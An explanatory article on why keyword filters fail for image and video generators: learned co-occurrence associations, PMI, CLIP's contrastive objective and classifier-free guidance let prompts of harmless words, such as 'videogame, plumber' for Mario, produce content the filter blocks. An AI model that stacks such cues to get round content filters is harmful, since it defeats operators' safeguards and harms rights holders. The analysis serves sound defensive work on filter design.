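# Learned associations in generative models and the limits of keyword filters

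## Keyword filters, generative models and co-occurrence

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. People describe what they want in a prompt, which is a piece of text, sometimes with an image attached. Forbidden content is output that the law or the policy of the company running the model rules out. Common examples are gore, sexual images and protected characters. One of the simplest safeguards is a keyword filter, which rejects any prompt that contains a word on a fixed list.

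A keyword filter can block a prompt that names forbidden content, but many prompts produce things they don't name. Someone who asks for a picture of a birthday party will probably get balloons, because balloons and birthday parties often appear together in the photographs the model was trained on. This is a learned association, a tendency to produce or expect one thing when given another, acquired from examples in which the two appeared together. Such associations are usually useful, because without them users would have to list every object they wanted in the picture. But they can also cause a prompt made only of harmless words to produce content the filter was meant to block.

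### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Their training material consists of pictures with captions. The training software adds random noise to a picture, anywhere from a trace to complete static, and a neural network (the denoiser) receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. The network has to predict the noise. In the notation of Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, training minimises the average of

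‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, x_t is the picture after t steps of noising, c is the caption in numerical form and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Nothing in this formula separates what the caption names from what merely happens to be in the picture. The network improves its score by using the caption to predict all of it.

Generation runs the other way:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
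2. The software draws a fresh field of pure noise, the size of the finished picture.
3. The denoiser predicts the noise in that field, given the encoded prompt, and the software removes a little of it. This step repeats, often many times.
4. What remains at the end is the picture.

The text encoder is usually a separately trained model. CLIP, a well-known example, was trained on pairs of images and captions to place each image close to its own caption in a shared numerical space, and far from other captions. Its numerical representations of words therefore reflect how people caption pictures as well as the words' dictionary meanings.

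The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise differs on every run. Holderrieth and Erives (2026) make this central to *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. They point out that a range of pictures can fit a request for a dog, some better than others, with no single best one. They describe that range as a probability distribution, and generation as a random draw from it. The prompt c selects the distribution over possible outputs, written p(x | c).

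This distribution only approximately matches the training data. Almost all image and video generators use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them so that pictures follow the prompt more closely. Holderrieth and Erives note that the outputs then no longer follow the distribution of the training data exactly, and that the main justification for the technique is that it works. If a tenth of the training pictures for some caption contain a dog, the share of generated pictures with a dog may therefore differ.

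Text-to-video models apply the same procedure to a stack of frames, and some add sound. LTX-2, an openly available model from Lightricks, has a large network stream for video and a smaller one for audio, and the two exchange information as they remove noise. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) write in *LTX-2* that the model captures the joint distribution of picture and sound given the text. Even a prompt that doesn't mention sound makes some soundtracks more likely than others. LTX-2 also appends learned vectors to the encoded prompt, and HaCohen and colleagues suggest that these may carry details missing from the prompt.

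Language models work in smaller pieces, but the same logic applies. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment in its vocabulary. The software draws one and adds it to the text that conditions the next draw. Aboulalaâ stresses that high probability in such a model means "typical, not correct". A highly probable fragment is also not necessarily something the user requested.

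### Where a service can check a request

An operator can intervene before generation, after it, or both. The available checks differ mainly in what they receive as input.

A keyword filter receives the words of the prompt. If W is the set of words in the prompt and K is the operator's list, the whole rule is:

reject the prompt if W and K have at least one word in common.

Real products add phrases to the list but work the same way. Amazon's cloud division sells one such filter, and AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* specifies that it blocks listed words and phrases by exact match, in both prompts and model responses. The filter is fast, needs little computing power and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can find out why it rejected a prompt by looking at the list. But it ignores word order, context and negation, and it cannot read an attached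 image.

A prompt classifier receives the same prompt but classifies it by meaning. It is a trained model, often a language model given a written policy to apply. The Amazon product offers a similar feature alongside its word filter. Customers can describe topics to avoid, such as illegal investment advice in a banking assistant, without listing the words that might express them (AWS, *Create your guardrail*).

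An output classifier receives the finished image, video or text and can block it before the user sees it. It is the only one of these checks that examines what the model produced, but the operator has to generate the output first, even if the classifier then blocks it.

Services commonly combine several kinds of safeguard. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes word lists, prompt classifiers and output classifiers as safeguards for one of the company's image generators. The layers described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) are all trained models. A language model checks the request against policy, and a second model, which takes both text and images, checks all the generator's inputs and the image it produces. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also checks output frames, audio transcripts and text descriptions of the scene.

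Operators apply different safety checks at different points. In Google Cloud's published list of safety codes for its image service, the check for dangerous content applies to the prompt, and the check for hate applies to both the prompt and the image. If a request's settings do not allow people or faces, the check for them applies to the image. Checking the image makes sense because a street scene can contain a face even if the prompt does not mention one.

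A keyword filter's result also depends on which version of the prompt it checks. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before the image generator received it, adding details where the request was vague. A keyword filter checks these added words, which the user did not choose, only if it runs after the rewrite.

### Misspelling, synonym and association

Suppose an operator wants no pictures of storms, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content, and puts the word "storm" on its blocklist. Prompts without that word can still produce pictures of storms in quite different ways.

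A user may misspell a blocked word such as "storm". "Strom" and "st0rm" pass an exact-match filter, but the text encoder may well treat them much like the correct spelling. The remedy is to normalise the prompt's spelling before comparing it with the list of blocked words.

The user may also ask for a storm in other words, with a synonym such as "tempest" or a paraphrase such as "lightning, black clouds and waves breaking over the harbour wall". A longer keyword list catches the synonym, but the paraphrase requires a check that works on meaning. The prompt contains enough information for such a check, since a careful reader would agree that it asks for a storm.

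When a model adds something by association, a reader will not find it in the prompt. "An old lighthouse on a rocky coast in November" does not mention a storm, but some of the resulting pictures may show one because lighthouses, rocky coasts and November often appear with bad weather in the model's training pictures. Each of these elements is a cue, a harmless part of a prompt that raises the probability of something the prompt does not name. Correcting the spelling or better understanding what the user said does not help here. A check on the prompt can catch the case only if it has some estimate of what the generator tends to add.

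The line between paraphrase and association is somewhat blurry. A prompt that lists enough visible features of a storm describes a storm, but people will disagree about how many features that takes. In clear cases, the distinction still separates a failure to recognize what the prompt describes from a failure to predict what the model will generate.

OpenAI made a related distinction in 2023, but based it on the user's intent. The DALL·E 3 system card uses the term "visual synonyms" for benign words that a user can choose in order to get content the company wants to moderate. It separately discusses benign prompts that show no such aim but sometimes produced suggestive images in an early version of the model. That version also sometimes produced public figures whom nobody had named. In response, OpenAI extended its list of blocked names and added an output classifier for public figures. Only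 the classifier can help when the prompt doesn't contain the name, because the blocklist then has nothing to match.

A user may trigger a learned association by accident or exploit it deliberately, and the prompt may be identical in both cases.

### Measuring what goes together

Describing associations exactly requires a measure. That measure is based on co-occurrence, the appearance of two things in the same training example, such as two words in one caption.

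Counting co-occurrences is not enough to identify associated words, because common words co-occur with almost everything. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) illustrates this with 15 million words of news agency text. The word "a" appeared shortly before "doctors" 41 times, while "nurses" appeared shortly after "doctors" only 30 times, so raw counts would rank "a" as the stronger association. The paper instead uses a formula from information theory, set out by Robert Fano in 1961, to compare each pair's actual frequency with the frequency expected by chance. On this scale, the pair with "a" scores 0.95 and the pair with "nurses" scores 10.7.

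The formula now goes by the name of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of examples that contain a and b, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. If a and b are independent, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is zero. The PMI is positive when a and b appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they appear together less often. Church and Hanks used base-2 logarithms. The example below uses natural logarithms, which changes the scale but not the order of the pairs.

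In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 captions, 2,000 mention a lighthouse, 5,000 mention a storm, and 200 mention both. If the words were independent, the expected number of captions with both would be 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 10. The actual number is 20 times as high, so the PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0.

Two things can have a high PMI even if one usually appears without the other. In this collection, a storm appears in 0.5% of all captions and 10% of lighthouse captions. That is a twentyfold increase, but 90% of lighthouse captions still mention no storm. Safety questions require both PMI, which measures how much a cue changes the probability of something appearing, and the conditional probability, which is how likely it is to appear when the cue is present.

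PMI is also unreliable for rare words. If two words each appear in only 10 of the million captions, the expected number of captions containing both by chance is 0.0001, so a single coincidence gives a ratio of 10,000 and a PMI above 9. Church and Hanks set aside pairs that appeared together five times or fewer. Strong negative associations between uncommon words are, by contrast, hard to detect, because it takes an enormous collection to show that the words appear together less often than expected by chance.

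In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) computed PMI over the captions of LAION-400M, a public training set of 400 million image-text pairs. They chose PMI over plain pair counts because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and they wanted to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of the individual words. After they dropped function words and every word with a frequency of 10,000 or less, 21,718 words remained, forming about 236 million possible pairs.

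Caption words are an imperfect proxy for what is in a picture, because people rarely describe everything they see. A photograph captioned "lighthouse at dusk" may show a black sky, and an image generator learns from the sky as well as from the caption. Caption statistics can therefore miss associations that the pictures contain.

### What the filter tests and where the risk lies

In the earlier example, an operator blocks the word "storm". We assume for simplicity that its generator reproduces the caption statistics exactly. The filter accepts the prompt "a lighthouse" because it contains no blocked word, but one in ten of the resulting pictures will contain a storm. If the service returns four pictures per request, the chance of at least one storm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The filter rejects the prompt "a lighthouse with no storm in sight", although its author and the operator both want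 a picture without a storm. This is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests by a safety measure. Both errors occur because the filter checks only the words in the prompt.

While building its 2023 output classifier for sexual imagery, OpenAI found that checking a prompt's text was a poor way to label the resulting picture. As a shortcut, the company had run a text check on the prompts behind its training pictures and given each picture the same label as its prompt, but prompts that the check flagged could still produce harmless pictures. OpenAI then cleaned the labels with a tool that scored the images themselves. On the test set where the classifier had done worst, its score rose from 73.9 to 81.1, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect separation. The gains on the other sets were smaller, and one set, where the score was already close to 100, showed none.

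The risk of a prompt c is P(x ∈ F | c), the probability that an output x drawn from the distribution for c falls in the set F of forbidden content. The keyword filter does not estimate this risk, because it only compares the prompt's words W with the blocked keywords K, and neither set contains information about the generator. If an operator replaced the model with one trained on entirely different pictures, the risk of a given prompt might change greatly, but the filter would still accept and reject the same prompts.

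## How models learn what goes together, and how cues add up

A prompt's risk depends on what the generator has learned to associate. Part of that learning takes place in the text encoder, which in many systems is CLIP or a similar model. CLIP's training task is simple enough that the optimal score can be derived mathematically, and that score is pointwise mutual information (PMI). This links caption counts fairly directly to a model's behaviour.

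### Matching captions to pictures

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but progress was slow because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. They then switched to the easier task of matching captions to pictures, which made training about four times as efficient as it was with even a simplified version of word prediction.

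The name for this kind of task is contrastive training. One round goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of N pictures with their captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption.
3. The software scores every picture against every caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction, times a scale factor that the model also learns. A batch of 32,768 produces more than a billion scores, and only 32,768 of them belong to real pairs.
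4. The software adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the real pairs and lower the others.

For a caption t_i and the picture x_i that came with it, training minimises

−log [ exp s(x_i, t_i) / Σ_j exp s(x_j, t_i) ]

where s is the score and the sum runs over all pictures in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right picture. The full loss averages this over all captions and includes the reverse task, in which each picture has to find its caption.

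Learning any regularity that helps the model match images with captions lowers its loss. If images with captions about lighthouses tend to show dark skies, a dark sky helps the model pick the right caption, so training strengthens the connection between lighthouses and dark skies.

### Why the ideal score is PMI

The result is older than CLIP. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, proved it for a general loss of this type, and the proof is short. Take a caption t and N pictures. One picture came with the caption, so it is a draw from p(x | t), and the others are random draws from p(x). If picture i is the match, the probability of the whole set is p(x_i | t) times the product of p(x) for all the other pictures. Comparing this with the same quantity for every other candidate, and cancelling the common factors, gives

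P(picture i is the match) = [ p(x_i | t) / p(x_i) ] / Σ_j [ p(x_j | t) / p(x_j) ]

No method of guessing can improve on these probabilities. The formula has the same form as the fraction in CLIP's loss, with p(x | t) / p(x) in place of exp s. The loss is therefore lowest when exp s is proportional to that ratio. Since p(x | t) equals p(x, t) / p(t), the logarithm of the ratio is log [ p(x, t) / ( p(x) p(t) ) ], which is the PMI of the picture and the caption.

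Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that the ideal score under CLIP's two-sided loss is pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same optimum for both widely used contrastive losses.

This PMI compares a whole picture with a whole caption, while the earlier lighthouse example compared two words. They are related because anything in a picture that makes a lighthouse caption more likely raises the picture's ideal score against that caption.

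Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why trained encoders only approximate the ideal: training may not find the best solution, and the product of two lists of fixed length cannot reproduce every possible pattern of PMI values. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that contrastive models need to learn PMI at all. PMI falls to minus infinity for pairs that never occur, which a bounded similarity cannot do, and closer approximations of mutual information (the average of PMI over all pairs) do not seem to produce better models. CLIP's scale factor weakens the first objection, though it does not remove the limit imposed by fixed-length lists. Radford and colleagues capped the factor at 100, so scores can run from −100 to 100, and a ratio of e⁻¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero.

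In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) treated a trained CLIP model's scores as estimates of how much more likely each picture would be under a prompt such as "A photo of pets". They used these estimates to weight the training pictures for a new model. Partway through training, the new model identified pet breeds 2 to 8 percentage points more accurately than one trained without the weights. However, they had to reduce the scale factor from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow, so the test supports CLIP's ranking of pictures more than the exact size of its scores.

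### Recognising common and uncommon pairs

If CLIP's scores follow PMI, CLIP should recognise an object less reliably when it appears beside things it rarely appears with. Qu and Xie tested this with 200,000 pairs of words, chosen from the 21,718 they had extracted from LAION-400M's captions. In each pair, one word named a category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other named something visible. Some of the pairs never occurred together in the captions. A language model wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, and an image generator called Flux.1-dev produced a picture from it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then identified the ImageNet object by choosing the category whose name scored highest against the picture.

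Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. This correlation must describe averages over many pictures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs by PMI than for the bottom 5%, a gap that makes the size of the effect easier to judge. When Qu and Xie averaged PMI over all the word pairs in each caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points. In their examples, CLIP recognised a banana served with pancakes but mistook a chambered nautilus on a corral fence for a night snake.

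The image generator also learned from captions, so it may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie's second test partly addresses this problem by using real ImageNet photographs of the objects that CLIP had to name. Onto each photograph, they pasted a small Flux-generated picture of another object at a random position, no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. Accuracy on the main object still rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

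Larger models narrowed the gap only a little. Across four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap on the generated pictures fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. Extra training on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of that kind to 1 point, but hardly changed the relationship on the generated pictures. Training on one kind of unusual combination therefore did little to help with another.

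The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text) built on CLIP's image encoder. Its accuracy gap was 15 points both on open-ended questions about photographs and on questions about text in images. Qu and Xie also tested a version of LLaVA that used OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is not public. PMI values from LAION-400M predicted its accuracy about as well. Large web collections apparently share many associations, so an operator may be able to use public captions as a rough guide to a model with undisclosed training data.

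LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" when the things in a yes/no question often appeared together in captions (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie read this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the picture shows. But the correlation they report covers questions to which "yes" was the correct answer, so better recognition of familiar pairs could produce the same pattern. The share of wrong "yes" answers would be better evidence of such a bias.

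Other evidence suggests that CLIP handles new combinations fairly well. For *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected real photographs of sets of objects that had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. The models had to match captions to photographs in one task and photographs to captions in the other. When finding the photograph for a caption, they did about as well on new combinations as on known ones, and when finding the caption for a photograph, they did only slightly worse. The average frequency of the individual objects in training predicted success, using a type of average that a single rare object pulls down.

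The two studies test CLIP on different tasks. When it matches a caption to a photograph, CLIP can use every object it recognises. When it names one object, it has to ignore the rest, and misleading surrounding objects reduce its accuracy most in this task. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if the complete set had never occurred, even if some pairs within it were common. CLIP seems able to represent objects separately and still favour familiar pairings when it has to choose.

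### From recognition to generation

All these experiments measure recognition, such as whether a model can identify a nautilus on a fence. They don't test whether a generator adds a fence that nobody requested. It is reasonable to infer that generators have similar biases, since they learn from similar captions and often use the same encoders, but confirming this would require testing the generators themselves.

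In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used trained classifiers to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the pictures whose captions contained the word. They then used two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to generate pictures of each kind of person and calculated the same share. In a linear fit, the shares in the training data accounted for 64% of the variation in one version's output and 63% in the other's. The results for CLIP were similar.

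Because the prompts did not mention gender, this result directly links co-occurrence in a collection of captioned pictures to what a generator adds. The collection is still a proxy for the training data, because these versions of Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of a larger, related collection. More than a third of the variation is unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from indirect links, in which a word acquires an association from other words that often appear beside it. Gender is also an attribute of almost every picture of a person, so the study doesn't show how well the same line would predict something that appears in one picture in a thousand, as forbidden content might.

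Image generators also have trouble with things that rarely go together. *DOS* (2025) reports that objects with dissimilar typical backgrounds appear together less often in captions, and attributes some of the generators' failures on such pairs to this imbalance. Better models have not removed the problem. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes generators as struggling with objects with unusual attributes.

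### Multiplying the evidence

A prompt usually contains several cues, and their effects can combine. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Let F now stand for the event that the output contains some particular thing that the prompt does not name, such as a storm. For a single cue a, Bayes' rule gives

P(F | a) = P(a | F) P(F) / P(a)

P(not F | a) = P(a | not F) P(not F) / P(a)

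Dividing the first line by the second removes P(a):

P(F | a) / P(not F | a) = [ P(F) / P(not F) ] × [ P(a | F) / P(a | not F) ]

The left side is the odds of a storm given the cue, and the first factor on the right is the odds before considering the cue. The second factor is the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how often the cue appears in pictures with a storm divided by how often it appears in pictures without one.

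With three cues, the likelihood ratio becomes P(a, b, c | F) / P(a, b, c | not F). Suppose that the cues are conditionally independent. This means that among pictures with storms, the presence of one cue reveals nothing about the others, and that the same holds among pictures without storms. Each probability then splits into a product, and

odds(F | a, b, c) = odds(F) × LR(a) × LR(b) × LR(c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each cue adds a fixed amount of evidence. CLIP's scores would have the same additive form if the encoded prompt were the sum of its encoded parts. Real text encoders are more complicated, but the comparison shows that several weak cues can add up to a strong one without any special mechanism in the model.

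Likelihood ratios are close relatives of PMI. The exponential of PMI(a, F) is P(a | F) / P(a), which compares pictures containing storms with all pictures. The likelihood ratio compares them with pictures without storms. When storms are rare, these are almost the same comparison. In the earlier collection of a million captions, 4% of storm captions and 0.2% of all captions mentioned a lighthouse, a ratio of 20. Among captions without a storm, the share was 0.18%, so the likelihood ratio is about 22. In general, if p = P(F) and r = exp PMI(a, F), then

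LR(a) = r (1 − p) / (1 − r p)

The two part company when rp, the probability of F given the cue, is no longer small.

Suppose something appears in one output in a thousand, so its odds are 1:999, and there are three independent cues for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Cues in the prompt | Odds | Probability per picture | Chance of at least one in four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:999 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
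| One | 10:999 | 1% | 4% |
| Two | 100:999 | 9% | 32% |
| Three | 1,000:999 | 50% | 94% |

Each cue multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the first adds less than one percentage point to the risk and the third adds 41. An operator who tested each cue separately would find that 99% of the pictures were harmless each time. A rule that rejected any word with a risk above 5% would accept all three. If the operator lowered the limit enough to catch them, the rule would also reject every prompt that contained just one of these words, and almost all of those prompts are harmless.

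Ratios of about this size do occur in image generators. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for photos of young, middle-aged and old people doing different kinds of exercise. Women appeared in roughly 60% of the pictures for "jogging", while men appeared in about 80% of those for "running". If the remaining pictures of runners showed women, replacing "running" with its near-synonym "jogging" raised the odds of a woman from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six.

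### When cues overlap, combine or conflict

Real cues are seldom independent. Lighthouses usually stand on coasts, so once a prompt mentions a lighthouse, "on a rocky coast" adds little information about the weather. The exact rule, which requires no assumption about independence, takes the cues one at a time:

LR(a, b, c) = LR(a) × LR(b | a) × LR(c | a, b)

Here LR(b | a) compares only pictures that already contain a. If the second and third cues completely repeat the first, their factors are 1 and the probability in the example stays at 1%. If each still contributes a factor of 3, the odds become 90:999 and the probability is about 8%. In both cases, multiplying the separate ratios would give 50%, which greatly exaggerates the risk.

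Considering cues separately can also underestimate their combined effect. Red and green each appear in all kinds of pictures, but together they suggest Christmas. Suppose each colour is prominent in 20% of Christmas pictures and 20% of other pictures. In Christmas pictures the two colours always appear together, so 20% of these contain both. In other pictures they are independent, so only 4% contain both. Each colour alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero with Christmas, but the pair has a likelihood ratio of 5. Researchers have ranked single keywords by co-occurrence to find words that evoke protected characters. A ranking of this kind would miss both colours.

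Counting combinations directly would solve this problem if there were enough data. Qu and Xie point out that PMI extends to any number of words:

log [ p(c₁, …, cₙ) / ( p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ) ) ]

This measures how much more often the whole set occurs than it would by chance, so it includes the overlap between the cues themselves. Subtracting the value for the cues alone from the value for the cues plus F removes that overlap and gives log [ P(F | cues) / P(F) ], the quantity an operator wants. But the 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list form about 1.7 trillion different triples. If each of the 400 million captions contained ten of these words, the collection would hold 48 billion triples, counting repeats, so at least 97% of the possible triples would never occur.

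For most combinations, then, a count of zero is weak evidence about the risk. A generator can respond to a combination that was absent from its training data, just as the CLIP models tested by Wiedemer and colleagues handled sets of objects that had never appeared together in theirs. Any estimate for a new prompt has to generalise from smaller parts, and the crudest way to do that is to assume the parts are independent.

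Some cues have a likelihood ratio below 1 and make the outcome less likely. The combined associations of other words can outweigh even an explicit word. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. Both animals suggest night, and the generator produced a night scene with a moon. Maps of the connections between words and parts of the picture linked "howling" to the moon as well as to the wolf's mouth.

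Huberman and colleagues also examined when this happens. Diffusion models settle the layout and overall lighting in the early steps and the details later, and the later steps cannot undo the early ones. In the wolf example, night appeared in the first steps. When the researchers began with a prompt about a dog and a bird and later switched to the wolf and the bat, they got both animals in daylight. The simple calculation above weighs all the cues at once, but in a diffusion model the half-finished picture is an input to the next step, so something that appears early becomes a further cue for everything that fits with it.

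### How guidance amplifies associations

Classifier-free guidance can change how strongly these associations show up in the output. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. During training, the software randomly removes the caption from some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation, the software combines the two predictions:

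ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + γ [ ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt and γ for the strength of the guidance. At γ = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

A noise prediction also indicates in which direction the noisy picture would become more probable. In mathematical terms, it is proportional to the gradient of the log probability, with the sign reversed. Adding and subtracting predictions therefore resembles multiplying and dividing probabilities. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting distribution at each noise level as

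p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^(γ − 1)

The ratio in square brackets is the one that CLIP's ideal score estimates, and its logarithm is the PMI of the picture and the prompt. On this reading, guidance favours pictures that are much more common with the prompt than without it. Since Bayes' rule makes p(x | c) / p(x) equal to p(c | x) / p(c), the formula can also take the form

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^γ

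Here p(c | x) is the probability that the output x would have the cue c as its caption, and guidance raises that probability to the power γ. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common overall, but the prompt accompanies the first kind twice as often as the second. Without guidance, two thirds of the outputs are of the first kind. At γ = 3 the ratio of 2:1 becomes 8:1 and the share rises to 89%, and at γ = 5 it reaches 97%. If p(c | x) had one value for all outputs that contain F and another for all the rest, guidance would raise the likelihood ratio of every cue to the power γ. At γ = 2, one cue with a ratio of 10 would then have the same effect as two such cues without guidance.

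The formula helps explain why associations can become exaggerated, but it does not describe exactly what a generator does. Ho and Salimans warned that the difference between two outputs of a neural network is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier's log probability. Even if both predictions were perfect, the result would not match the formula, because guidance acts on noisy pictures, and a noisy picture could have come from many different clean ones. To produce the distribution in the formula, the software would have to average p(c | x)^γ over those clean pictures, but guidance averages p(c | x) first and then raises the result to the power γ. If γ is 2 and there are two equally likely clean pictures, one certain to have the caption and one certain not to, the average of the squares is 0.5, while the square of the average is 0.25. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with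 Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) sets out this mismatch in full.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculated the discrepancy in a case they could solve exactly. Outputs for the prompt follow a bell curve with variance 1, and outputs without a prompt follow one with variance 2. At γ = 3, the power formula predicts a variance of 0.5. Two standard procedures for removing the noise, which would give identical distributions without guidance, give variances of about 0.39 and 0.25. Both concentrate the outputs more than the formula predicts, and how much more depends on the choice of procedure, which has nothing to do with the prompt.

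Their second example is more relevant to unnamed content. It has two well-separated groups of outputs, one for each of two prompts. The power formula predicts that guidance will change almost nothing, because every finished output clearly belongs to one group. In practice, guidance still shifts the outputs, because the groups overlap while the outputs are noisy. The same could happen with the lighthouse. In a finished picture with a clearly visible lighthouse, the weather hardly affects the probability of the caption "a lighthouse". But early on, when the picture is only a blur, a dark sky may be some of the best evidence that it will become a lighthouse picture. Guidance could then push towards the dark sky during the steps that settle the layout.

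In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) modelled the outputs for a prompt as several distinct clusters and the outputs without a prompt as one broad cloud. In this model, guidance magnifies the features that set each cluster apart from the cloud, and concentrates the outputs around the one that the generator would produce if it started from zero noise. The concentration is limited, so some variety remains. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image generators. If the zero-noise picture of a lighthouse shows a storm, both effects may make storms more common. If it shows a calm evening, the concentration works against storms, and guidance could even make them rarer than in the training data.

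The strength of an association in the captions is therefore not enough to calculate how often the associated thing will appear. The reliable method is to generate pictures and count. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this for the prompt "a person with a disability" and found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the pictures. They did not count wheelchairs in the training data, so their result doesn't show how much was due to guidance and how much to the captions.

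## Image generators: content that appears without being named

The clearest measurements of unnamed content come from tests with copyrighted characters, whose names are easy to put on a blocklist and whom most people recognise at a glance. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image generators and one video generator on 50 characters, from Mickey Mouse to Pikachu.

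In their best-known example, the two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario, although the same words would fit many other characters.

To count such cases, He and colleagues generated a picture for each character and had GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, decide whether it showed a copyrighted character and which one. Six of them also labelled 200 pictures by hand, and GPT-4V agreed with the majority label on 82.5%. Its accuracy was only 69% when the question named the character to look for, perhaps because naming the character made GPT-4V more likely to answer "yes". Given these error rates, a difference of one or two characters out of 50 means little.

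The count also measures whether a character is recognized, not whether the image infringes copyright. For example, the earliest version of Mickey Mouse is in the public domain, but the familiar version with white gloves was still under copyright when He and colleagues wrote.

He and colleagues took most of their measurements on Playground v2.5, an openly available image generator. When the prompt was the character's name, about 60% of the characters appeared. A 60-word description without the name produced about 48%, and five well-chosen words did almost as well as the description. A perfect filter for names would have blocked the most reliable kind of prompt but left others that were nearly as reliable. DALL·E 3 refused prompts with characters' names but still drew recognisable characters from descriptions. He and colleagues give examples of this but no rate.

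Prompts with more words produced more of the 50 characters, up to a point. Prompts with 10, 20 and 50 words from one selection produced 14, 28 and 30 characters on average, as expected if the effects of the cues add up. Prompts with the characters' names also produced about 30, so the remaining 20 may be characters that the generator draws badly or that GPT-4V misses. The choice of words also mattered. Five words chosen by their frequency in captions produced 20 characters, more than ten words from the other selection.

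### Evidence that co-occurrence is the cause

Luxi He and colleagues had a language model suggest words for each character and compared several ways of ranking them. One way was to count how often each word appeared with the character's name in a large collection of texts. They did this for the captions of LAION-2B, a public set of image-text pairs, and for three text-only collections. In most comparisons, image generators produced the most characters when prompted with the words that ranked highest in the LAION captions.

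Caption counts predicted the generator's behaviour better than counts from ordinary text, which suggests that it learned to associate "videogame" and "plumber" with Mario from the captioned pictures it was trained on. Another possible explanation is that it draws Mario because those words describe him, and anyone who knows the games would think of him. But in that case, counts from ordinary text should have predicted its behaviour about as well as caption counts, since the web has plenty of writing about Mario.

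The evidence is not conclusive. Caption writers tend to mention visible things, while reviewers also mention plots and prices, so caption counts may have favoured words that are more useful for drawing the character. A decisive test would be to train two generators on collections that differ only in how often the words and the character appear together.

The ranking also used raw counts, which favour words that are common everywhere. Ranking by PMI might have found stronger cues, so the experiment doesn't show how effectively a few harmless words can produce content that the prompt doesn't name.

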